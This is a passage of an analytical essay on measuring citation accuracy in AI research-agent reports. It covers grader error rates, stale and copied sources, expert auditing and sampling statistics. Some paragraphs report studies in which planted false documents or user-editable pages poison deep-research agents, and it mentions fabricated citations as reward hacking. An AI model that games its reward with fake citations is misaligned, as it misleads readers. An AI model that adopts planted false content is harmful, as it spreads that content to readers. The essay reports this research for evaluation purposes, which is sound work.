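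Suppose a grader passes 54% of citations, accepts 8% of unsupported ones and rejects 30% of supported ones. These error rates are illustrative, though similar to some in the PwC benchmark. The share of citations that are actually supported is then (0.54 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.08), or about 74%. Out of 1,000 citations, the grader would pass 519 of the roughly 742 with support and 21 of the 258 without it, for a total of 540. It would therefore report a 46% failure rate when the true rate is 26%, and almost half of the reported failures would be supported citations that it wrongly rejected.

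An over-strict grader can still overstate how many citations have support. Its errors cancel out when the true support rate equals false acceptance rate ÷ (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate). Above that rate the grader understates support, and below it the grader overstates support. If a grader accepts 8% of unsupported citations and rejects 30% of supported ones, its errors cancel out at a true support rate of 21%. For GPT-5.4-mini in the PwC benchmark, that rate is about 43%. Only 18% of the pairs had support, so the grader overstated support by passing 26%. Most commercial systems in the published studies probably have true support rates well above 43%, so a grader with similar error rates would overstate their failure rates.

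A lenient grader has the opposite effect. Hwang and colleagues found the ScholarQA-CS2 grader more lenient than researchers. It was given only the excerpts the agent had chosen, and the agent would naturally choose the passages that best fit the claim. The graders in the PwC benchmark were given text from the web pages, which may partly explain why they were strict.

The correction is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If the false rejection rate in the example were 20% instead of 30%, the true rate would be 64%, and if it were 40%, the true rate would be 88%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the grader does better than guessing. Even a perfect correction would fix only the average. It can't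 identify which citations the grader misjudged, so a training procedure that rewards individual citations would still reward the wrong ones.

### Why error rates don't carry over

The PwC benchmark and the study by Onweller and colleagues come from the same company and use the same kind of pipeline. But if we correct the study's results with the benchmark's error rates, the answer depends on which grader's rates we use. An observed rate of 54% becomes 59% with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, 79% with Claude Opus 4.6's, and an impossible 102% with gpt-oss-120b's. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their grader by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they don't report its error rates.

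Their results do put an upper limit on the false rejection rate. A grader that rejects 30% of supported citations and accepts 8% of unsupported ones can't pass more than 70% of citations, even if every citation is good. Their grader passed 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so its false rejection rate on those reports was below about 23%, unless chance raised the pass rate a lot. The corrected figure of 74% therefore illustrates the arithmetic, and we shouldn't read it as an estimate of how often research agents cite correctly.

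Goo and colleagues provide a clearer case. They tested five graders on 208 scientific claims from SciFact, where people had judged whether a research passage supports each claim, and then on citations in answers that language models had written from scientific papers. The table covers the three graders for which they report detailed results on a shared sample of 300 of these citations. AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI are small models built to compare a claim with a passage.

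| Grader | False acceptance, SciFact | False rejection, SciFact | Citations passed in model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 46% | 10% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% | 93% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 3% | 75% | 82% |

If the SciFact error rates applied to the model-written answers, DeBERTa-NLI could pass at most about 25% of citations and GPT-4o at most 46%, but they passed 82% and 93%. Both must have wrongly rejected a far smaller share of supported citations in the model-written answers than on SciFact, perhaps because language models often stay close to the wording of the passage they cite. Goo and colleagues cite the SciFact results as evidence that false rejection causes much of the strict graders' higher failure rates. That may still be true, but we can't use the SciFact rates to estimate how much of the difference false rejection explains.

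The five graders flagged between about 3% and 18% of the citations in the same answers as unsupported. They mostly agreed about which citations had support, but 60% to 80% of the citations that one grader flagged as unsupported passed with another. A study that reports a failure rate without naming its grader therefore omits a choice that could change the rate several-fold.

A grader's accuracy also depends on how hard the bad citations are to detect. Goo and colleagues set a threshold for AttrScore-3B so that it caught 90% of one set of unsupported citations. These were fairly easy to detect because the passages came from the right paper but were the wrong ones for the claim. The same threshold caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage is about the same subject but contradicts the claim. A stricter threshold could catch 90% of these too, but the grader would then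 flag about 46% of the citations in the model-written answers.

Planted errors have the same limitation. A reversed claim is usually easier to detect than a sentence that drops one qualification from its source, so a grader tested mainly on reversed claims will seem more accurate than it is on real reports. Accuracy also depends on which system wrote the report, since heavy paraphrasing is harder to compare with the source than copied text. Correcting several systems' scores with a single pair of error rates assumes that the grader is equally accurate on all of them.

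A better approach is to have people label a random sample of citations from the same reports. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how this works for a different task, deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper make a similar point. People labelled 164 pairs of comments, and GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The paper used these rates to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and its margins of error include the uncertainty from the small labelled sample. The correction assumes that the grader's error rates were constant across the full set.

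### Judging references without the page

A grader that has to find the evidence itself can do much worse. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 100 references, half real and half invalid. Each model saw the title, authors, year and venue of one reference at a time and had to decide whether it matched a real publication. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had web search through an outside service.

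The models' average accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing. They recognised 30% of the real references and 46% of the invalid ones. Only Baidu's ERNIE got more than half right, scoring 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 real ones.

Lack of knowledge alone can't explain these results, because a model that knew nothing should score about 50%. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they required every detail to be accurate and a model could reject a real paper over a small error in its year or venue. The real references may also have been unusually hard to find, because an automatic search had already failed to match many of those that people checked by hand for the study. Xu and colleagues also note, about another experiment with the same service, that the service's search setting may not match the companies' own search tools. The test shows that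 switching on search doesn't make a model a reliable checker, but it provides little evidence about graders that receive the cited page.

Xu and colleagues had much better results with a program that compares titles against bibliographic databases and the web. When people checked samples of its verdicts on references written by language models, it was right about all 400 it had accepted and 98% of the 400 it had rejected. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* also reports a pipeline that did better than the 13 models. It detected 78% of 73 fabricated references, though it sometimes flagged real citations as fabricated.

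The program's rejections were far less reliable on published papers. Almost all references in those papers are good, so even a very low false rejection rate produces many false alarms. The program flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations for human review, and people confirmed only 739 of them as invalid. Another 1,301 were valid, and the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources.

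### When the grader remembers a different answer

Graders don't always use the evidence they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short factual questions. Each grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference. The researchers then replaced some of the references with wrong answers. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor. The candidate answer "Bing Russell" should then have passed because it matched the reference, but GPT-4o marked it wrong, reasoning that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

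GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were replaced with randomly chosen ones. Most of its errors were false rejections. It rejected 86% of the candidates that matched the new reference and accepted about 15% of those that contradicted it by giving the original answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, more often made the opposite error. It accepted most of the matching candidates, but also 76% of those that gave the original answer.

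Several results suggest that memory caused these errors. When the replacement was the answer the grader would have given, its accuracy hardly changed. The drop in accuracy was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which models have probably memorized less firmly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the drop on science questions from 49 points to 34, while asking it to reason step by step increased it to 66.

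Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in larger models, and some of the larger models they tested were worse than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 14 points on the science questions, while the ordinary version lost 49. Newer graders may therefore have much less of this weakness, at least when the reference is a short answer. A cited page is longer, and the grader has to find the relevant sentence before it can compare anything.

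The study didn't test citations, but the same tendency could lead a grader to pass a claim that matches what it learned in training even though the cited page doesn't mention it, or to fail a claim that the page supports because it learned something different.

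## If the cited page supports a claim, is the claim true?

A claim can be false even if the cited page supports it, because the page itself may be wrong or out of date. The page may also repeat another page's error, so that several citations amount to one source. A grader that checked only for support would pass these false claims even if it never misjudged support. Some newer graders assess the sources themselves, but researchers have tested them less.

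### What attribution leaves out

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines attribution. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree that, "according to the source", the statement holds. In one example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out is attributable to the paragraph, even though the paragraph doesn't give his age.

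If the paragraph had wrongly put Harrison's birth in 1944, the statement that he was 24 would be attributable instead. The test would still be working as intended, because it checks only whether a statement follows from the paragraph.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether claims are true. They wanted to know whether a system uses its evidence accurately, so they treat the source as given and leave the choice of trustworthy sources to the system. They write that judging truth would require combining attribution with other measures, such as source quality. Judging attribution alone is also easier because annotators only have to compare two texts, and the annotators reached moderate to high agreement.

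Not every later grader clearly separates support from truth. Leung and colleagues tell their grader that it is an "expert fact-checker evaluating factual accuracy", but instruct it to give a 1 whenever the page supports the claim. A reader who saw a score of 90% under that description could easily mistake it for the share of claims that are true.

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a report can have entirely accurate citations and still be false or obsolete. It calls this the Citation-Alignment Fallacy and counts FACT and LiveResearchBench's citation check among the methods that can't detect it. The objection is sound in principle, but its practical importance depends on how often agents rely on false or outdated pages.

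### Wrong and outdated pages

Agents that find a convincing false page often accept its claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model devise a false conclusion for each task in DeepResearchBench and write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news stories, blogs or posts. The researchers confirmed by hand that the conclusions were false. They then exposed Gemini Deep Research and two open-source agents, each run on three models, to these documents.

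Zhu and colleagues found that planting one document designed to support a false conclusion raised the average share of reports endorsing that conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. The document's position in the search results made little difference, and adding more documents had no consistent effect. They didn't test whether the planted documents would pass a citation check, but a grader checking only for support would have little reason to fail a citation to one. The figure applies to cases where an agent has already encountered such a page and doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

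Retracted papers are a real example of this problem. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that 212 of 400 randomly chosen papers, all retracted at least two years earlier, had been cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. Some authors may cite a retracted paper to criticise it, but among 24 late citations that the researchers could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. That sample is too small to give a general rate, and the citations came from academic literature, which research agents read, not from the agents themselves.

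A strict support check would pass a claim that accurately repeated a finding from a retracted paper and cited that paper. A grader can't rely on its training to catch such cases. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three models running without web access could rarely identify retracted papers.

Outdated pages cause a similar problem. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. They compared reports written with information from December 2025 with reports written as if knowledge ended in January 2025. The two sets got almost identical RACE scores for comprehensiveness, 50.02 and 50.04. RACE isn't given the citations, so this doesn't directly test a citation grader. But checking whether a cited page supports a claim would have the same weakness, because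 a claim that is out of date can still match the old page it cites.

### Pages written by machines

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% of Copilot's.

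Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts. It missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, so the true share of machine-written sources may be higher. The study covered ordinary search products, so the rate for research agents could differ.

A machine-written page can be accurate, and some of the pages Pangram flagged were on government websites. But if one model makes up a figure and another cites the page where it appears, the page supports the claim even though nobody measured the figure. One site in the sample, factually.co, warns visitors that "Accuracy is hard" and describes itself as an AI-powered research tool.

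People can also write pages to influence AI answers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that an agent's many searches often lead back to a small set of pages that outsiders can edit.

### Ten reports, one source

Copies of one report add no new evidence, but they are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The real share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and lacked the matching article for many copies.

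They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. Four models judged claims about invented people, such as which city someone was born in. The models couldn't have learned the answers in training, so they had to rely on the reports they received from invented outlets. Each claim appeared with one, three, five or ten identical reports, or with three differently worded reports. In some versions, a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore one source.

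The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true:

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies and note | 10 copies and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
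| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, which the researchers ran locally, accepted far more false claims with three copies of a report than with one. Their acceptance rates were lower with five and ten copies than with three, but still well above the rates with one. The note made no significant difference to either model. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet.

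Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim that came with the note. It had accepted about 64% of the claims when given a single report, so it should have accepted about as many with the note if it had simply treated the copies as one report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning. A table listing the same original source for every report had almost the same effect, while a false note calling the copies independent didn't significantly raise acceptance.

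Copies of a report could influence Gemini 2.5 Pro too when it wasn't told where the reports came from. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the false claims with one report and 59% with three copies. It accepted all of them with three differently worded reports, though nothing showed that those reports were independent.

These models are small or date from 2025, and the claims were single sentences without the context of a real article. The test also differs from a support check, which should pass all of these reports because each states the claim. Its results matter most for graders that judge truth or reward corroboration.

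One remedy is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into real articles and showing phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Its acceptance of false claims fell from 57% to 9% for reprints and from 67% to 14% for articles that a language model had reworded. The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had found those articles with the same detector. Human rewriting was much harder to detect. The detector recognised only 17% of news articles that shared a source with an earlier one but had different wording.

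### Grading the sources themselves

Some graders now directly score whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the grader trace each cited page to its "evidence root", where its evidence originated. Two websites that reprint the same press release share a root, while reporters who interviewed witnesses separately have different ones.

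The grader checks whether the main claim has a citation, whether at least two sources support it, and whether those sources have separate origins. It then checks how the answer handles agreement or conflict between them. The score, from 1 to 7, depends on how many of these checks the answer passes before failing one.

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed an automatic check of the final answer, yet 33.2% failed because their citations led back to a single root. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

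Judging independence is hard for many models. On 1,160 test cases, open-weight models without special training matched the reference score 22% to 87% of the time. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task matched it 84% of the time. They then used this model to train another to write answers from fixed search results. According to a separate grader, the share of answers that passed the independence check rose from 31% to 62%.

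Requiring two independent sources doesn't suit every claim. A company's annual report may be the best source for the revenue it declared, and a news story about the report adds nothing. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that required two separate sources rejected half of the true claims because the researchers had given those claims only one source.

Simpler measures of source diversity can miss copying. *Super Research* (2026) penalises a report if one reference accounts for too many of its citations. Ten reprints of the same text on ten websites would look diverse by that measure.

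Other graders rate the quality of each source. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) score cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including factual accuracy, freshness, ownership and the author's accountability. On 45 pages, their grader's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.37 points for accuracy and 0.91 for freshness, the criterion most relevant to outdated pages. The researchers had adjusted the grader using the same pages, so its errors on new pages could be larger.

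In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead rate whether a type of source suits the subject. A personal blog might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They found that 27.1% of 761,495 citations from ten models were to unsuitable types of source. For 19.8% of all citations, this was the only fault, so a check that the page supports the claim would probably have passed them.

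The choice of criterion can reverse a ranking. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations, compared with 12.3% for Claude Haiku, but it cited unsuitable types of source 8.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku. Neither measure shows whether the claims are true, since an official page can be outdated and a specialist's blog can be right.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that reports answering questions about public debates can be one-sided even when their sources are good. Metales and colleagues write that ten independent reports can repeat the same error.

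### Can a reader trace the error?

One argument for support checks is that they let readers trace a false claim to its origin. Rashkin and colleagues similarly wanted users and designers to see how far the evidence supports a statement. A reader who opens the cited page and finds the error there can see where the claim came from. If the page doesn't support the claim, the reader can't tell whether the agent misread it, took the claim from another page or invented it.

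This is a good reason to check support, but it helps only if someone opens the page. Seo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that users rarely do. Jin and colleagues cite a study in which citations increased trust even when users hadn't checked them carefully. Adding a supporting citation to a false claim may therefore make more readers believe it.

The reader must also be able to recognise the error. Zhu and colleagues asked five models with web search to assess the planted documents directly, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. This selection means the result doesn't measure how well models detect false pages, but it does show that agents adopted conclusions from documents that a focused check could identify as misleading. Having another agent verify the finished report claim by claim reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

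A single lookup would usually reveal that a paper has been retracted. OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers it contained from the sample of 400. A copied claim is harder to trace because the link may lead only to a reprint. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) reported that Google's and OpenAI's agents relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original sources, which leaves the reader at least one more step to trace. A grader that checks only whether the cited page supports the claim gives the agent no credit for citing the original.

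## What can be checked when redoing the research is too costly?

A grader can check a quoted figure by opening one page, but it has to repeat some of the research to find what a report omitted. Hiring specialists doesn't fully solve this. In one study, PhD-level specialists working unaided judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly, although they did much better when they could compare their verdicts with a program's evidence. Random spot checks can be used to estimate how often a system's citations fail, but not to show that an individual report is free of errors.

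### What each kind of content takes to check

Suppose a research agent writes a report on public chargers for electric cars. Its contents might include the following:

| Content | Example | What it takes to check | What a citation check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted figure | The country had 12,000 public chargers in 2024 | One page | All of it |
| Synthesis | Chargers pay for themselves sooner in cities than on motorways | Several pages, read together | Each source separately |
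| Absence or completeness | No study has compared public and private operators | A new search | Usually nothing |
| Computed result | At 22% growth a year, there will be about 40,000 chargers by 2030 | A rerun | The inputs at most |
| Omission | The report doesn't mention that a subsidy has ended | A new search | Nothing |

A grader that checks one claim-citation pair at a time can fail a sound synthesis because no single page states the whole conclusion. It can also pass a conclusion that one study supports but three others contradict.

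A claim that something does not exist is easier to refute than to confirm. A single study comparing the two kinds of operator would refute the claim in the table, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exists. Citing a recent review article that makes the same claim helps, but without such an article there is usually no source to cite.

The charger forecast takes seconds to recalculate, but other computed results are expensive to reproduce. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to invent a new method for training models. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result was 15% of the improvement of a human-designed method. Repeating such experiments could cost about as much as running them the first time.

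A citation check misses omissions because it starts from the sentences in the report. If an agent leaves out an inconvenient study, the report has no claim or link about that study to check.

### How well do specialists check claims?

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can reliably judge the claims in research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each student wrote six research questions, and agents from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project answered them. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident judging, one from each agent. Huang and colleagues selected about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important and likely to be wrong.

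The students had to decide whether the published literature supported each sentence, regardless of what the report cited. A sentence passed only if every factual part had support and no equally credible source contradicted it. This test is broader than checking whether the cited page supports the sentence, and closer to testing whether the sentence is true.

To measure the students' accuracy, Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the others. The part of the collection used for testing had 143 of these. They had planted an error in 120 of them, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The students knew that there was a hidden test and that their full pay depended on passing it.

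The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors. The other 23 claims were correct, so at most 23 of the students' 56 mistakes were wrong rejections, and they must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors.

Specialists may misjudge fewer than 39% of ordinary claims, because only 27% of the test claims without planted errors lacked support. If all 56 mistakes were planted errors that the students accepted, and they missed natural errors at the same rate, they would have judged about 87% of the claims without planted errors correctly. Specialists' labels may therefore be fairly accurate on average and still miss nearly half of the errors.

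A pilot study suggests why the task is hard. A difficult claim could take hours to resolve, and annotators' attention declined over long sessions. Annotators were also slower and made more mistakes when a report was even slightly outside their specialty, such as when someone who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report about retrieval, or vice versa. Adding a second annotator didn't help much, because people outside their exact specialty tended to defer to the first.

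The full collection has 944 claims from 20 reports and took over 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. Experts spent about 20 hours per report and covered an average of 47 claims in each, though a report can contain hundreds.

### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues then gave the same students a different task. In their Audit-then-Score procedure, the specialists' first verdicts and reasons form a provisional benchmark. An automatic checker judges the same claims and must give evidence and a written argument wherever it disagrees with the benchmark. An auditor compares this argument with the existing reasons and revises the verdict if the checker's argument is stronger. The checker gets its score only after these revisions.

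The students acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger checker each time. Huang and colleagues told them that both their own labels and the checker's contained mistakes, but didn't tell them how good the checker was.

| Round | Checker | Students' accuracy on hidden claims | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
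| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audit rounds took about half as long as the first round of labelling. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the study, gives a plausible reason for the improvement. An expert labelling from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two arguments.

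The paper's breakdown of individual decisions matches the accuracy figures for the first audit round. The students and the checker disagreed on 63 of the 143 hidden claims. The checker was right about 40 of these, and the students adopted its verdict on 32 of them. It was wrong about the other 23, and the students adopted its verdict on four, whereas auditors who always deferred to the checker would have been wrong on all 23.

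The method corrects a label only when the students and the checker disagree. Both were wrong about another 16 claims, so those labels stayed wrong. A stronger checker in a later round can expose such errors, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

Some of the improvement may have come from the students looking at their labels a second time, since no round asked them to recheck without a checker's argument. Accuracy in the later rounds also depended on how many disputes the students settled. Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions as if the students had reviewed only a random portion of the disputes in each round. With half reviewed, accuracy still reached 85.3% by the last round, and with a quarter, 76.2%.

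### A checker that does its own searches

DeepFact-Eval, the checker in the last two rounds, works much like a research agent. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then returns to each document with specific questions, because a summary can leave out the detail needed to judge a claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again, up to its budget limit.

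Huang and colleagues compared it with simpler checkers on the 621 test claims, using GPT-4.1 unless stated otherwise. SAFE and FIRE look for evidence in short search snippets, and GPT-Researcher is a research agent that the team adapted for checking. The paper gives accuracy, precision and recall. The column for unsupported claims accepted is calculated from these, assuming that about 61% of the claims had support, as nearly all the published figures imply.

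| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | about 41% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, 5 claims at a time | 77.9% | 12% | about 38% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, 10 claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | about 44% | $0.21 |
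| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 20% | Not reported |

The snippet-based checkers did no better than labeling every claim "supported", which would have scored about 61%. SAFE mostly erred by rejecting good claims. Huang and colleagues explain that the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a document, and these checkers tend to answer "unsupported" when they can't find it. GPT-Researcher often made the opposite mistake, accepting a source that was merely on the same topic. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

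At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking ten related claims at a time would reduce this to about $63. But grouping nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims that got through, which is a large loss for a user who wants to catch errors, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor.

### Could the checker and the benchmark drift together?

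DeepFact-Eval helped produce the labels it was later graded against. If a student adopted a wrong label because of it in round 2 or 3, the benchmark would count DeepFact-Eval's mistake as a correct answer. Most of the competing checkers could not influence the labels this way. None of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, so Huang and colleagues scored them against the existing labels without auditing the cases where they disagreed. DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead over GPT-Researcher may therefore be partly due to its influence on the labels.

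Two results suggest that drift isn't the main explanation. First, the students' accuracy on the hidden claims rose in every round, and the checker couldn't change the answers to those claims, which were fixed in advance. Second, DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench, two older collections that it wasn't used to label. These rates are close to its 83.4% on its own benchmark, though many of the older claims are simpler.

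When people re-examined the cases in the older collections where the checker and the label disagreed, they often found that the checker was right, and its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% and 93.0%. Those estimates are probably too high, because re-examining only the disagreements can correct labels that wrongly counted against the checker but can't reveal cases where the checker and the label agreed on a wrong answer.

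The hidden claims are also a weak test of whether the students drifted toward rejecting too many claims. Because 120 of the 143 claims contained errors, the students' score would rise even if the checker's arguments simply made them more suspicious. Students who rejected every claim would score 83.9%, so suspicion alone can't explain the final 90.9%, but they could have reached that score while wrongly rejecting 13 of the 23 sound claims. A more even mix of sound and faulty claims would show whether the revised labels had become too strict.

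Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the tendencies of its checkers and auditors. They plan to have experts re-audit it whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. But experts who see only the same checker's arguments may repeat its mistakes, and experts who see no arguments may be as unreliable as the students were in round 0. Evidence from an unrelated checker would be a better safeguard. A simple first test would be to score DeepFact-Eval against the labels from round 1, which it had not yet influenced.

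### What spot checks can and cannot do

People can also check a random sample of a report's citations. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 10 of them unsupported, and a reader checks 10 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad citation is:

- 1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) = 0.67

The reader would therefore find nothing wrong a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a bad citation, the reader would have to check 25. The chance depends heavily on how many there are:

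| Unsupported citations out of 100 | Chance that 10 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 90% |

Checking ten citations and finding no problems is weak evidence that a report is sound. Even if 24 of a report's 100 citations are unsupported, a random sample of ten will miss all of them about 5% of the time. If the report's conclusion depends on a single bad citation among the 100, the sample has only a 10% chance of including it.

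Spot checks are more useful for measuring a system's average failure rate, since the sample can come from many reports. But comparing two similar systems takes a large sample. If their true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of checks needed for each is roughly:

- checks per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good systems to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from 15% takes about 680 checks per system. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 200, and 10% from 11% takes about 14,700.

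Checks in *DeepFact* took 25 minutes on average. At that pace, people would need almost 570 hours across the two systems to compare 10% with 15%. Checking a claim only against its cited page should be quicker.

An automatic grader can check thousands of citations cheaply, but its errors make the systems being compared look more alike. Suppose it accepts 8% of unsupported citations and rejects 30% of supported ones, as in the earlier example. True failure rates of 10% and 15% would then appear as about 36% and 39%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3, and the number of checks needed to detect it rises from 680 to about 3,800 per system. This assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both systems. If it isn't, the measured gap can be biased, and checking more citations won't correct the bias.

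The formula also treats the checks as independent, but citations from the same report often fail together because the agent had trouble with the subject. With 20 citations from each report and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the required sample nearly doubles. Spreading the checks across many reports is therefore better than checking many citations in a few reports.

Huang and colleagues chose claims that were important and risky, which should catch more serious errors per hour in a single report than random sampling would. The failure rate among these claims will overstate the rate for the whole report unless the researchers correct for how they chose them.

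Sampling can therefore estimate average failure rates, and penalties tied to spot checks could influence an agent's behaviour. But sampling can't certify that a report's unchecked claims are sound, and it can't find omissions because it only examines what the report contains.

### DREAM: redoing part of the research

To look for omissions, a grader needs its own list of what the report should contain. In DREAM, the grading system that Ben Avraham and colleagues propose, an agent builds this list by researching the question on the web, arXiv and GitHub before reading any report. It turns the essential facts into yes-or-no questions, and a language model then checks whether the report answers them.

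For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, the list included whether the report said that ByteDance would keep 19.9% of a new joint venture and that the current deadline was January 23, 2026. The RACE criteria for the same question were more general, such as whether the report gave the deadline and discussed the lawsuits, so an old report with an expired deadline could satisfy them.

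In the test with 20 fast-changing questions, RACE's comprehensiveness scores barely changed, but DREAM's coverage score fell from 79.4 for current reports to 44.8 for reports limited to what was known in January 2025, and to 22.3 for reports limited to January 2024. Some of this drop is built into the test, because the older reports can't contain the recent facts on the checklist. The experiment still shows that a new search can detect outdated reports that RACE's criteria miss.

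DREAM also searches for evidence about individual claims, ignoring the report's own citations. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one plausible false claim that had a matching citation. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, DREAM's factuality score fell roughly in line with the true error rate. FACT's score, which depends only on the cited pages, did not change.

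For a third measure, of reasoning, an agent writes questions about the report's argument and a plan for checking the answers against outside sources. On 10 questions, the researchers compared sound reports with fluent versions containing deliberate flaws, such as circular arguments. The flawed versions scored about 40% lower on reasoning than the originals with DREAM and about 9% lower with RACE, which rated several of them above the originals. These flaws were probably easier to detect than the single small faults in *Time to REFLECT*.

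When Ben Avraham and colleagues graded three open-source research agents, the citation and factuality scores ranked them differently:

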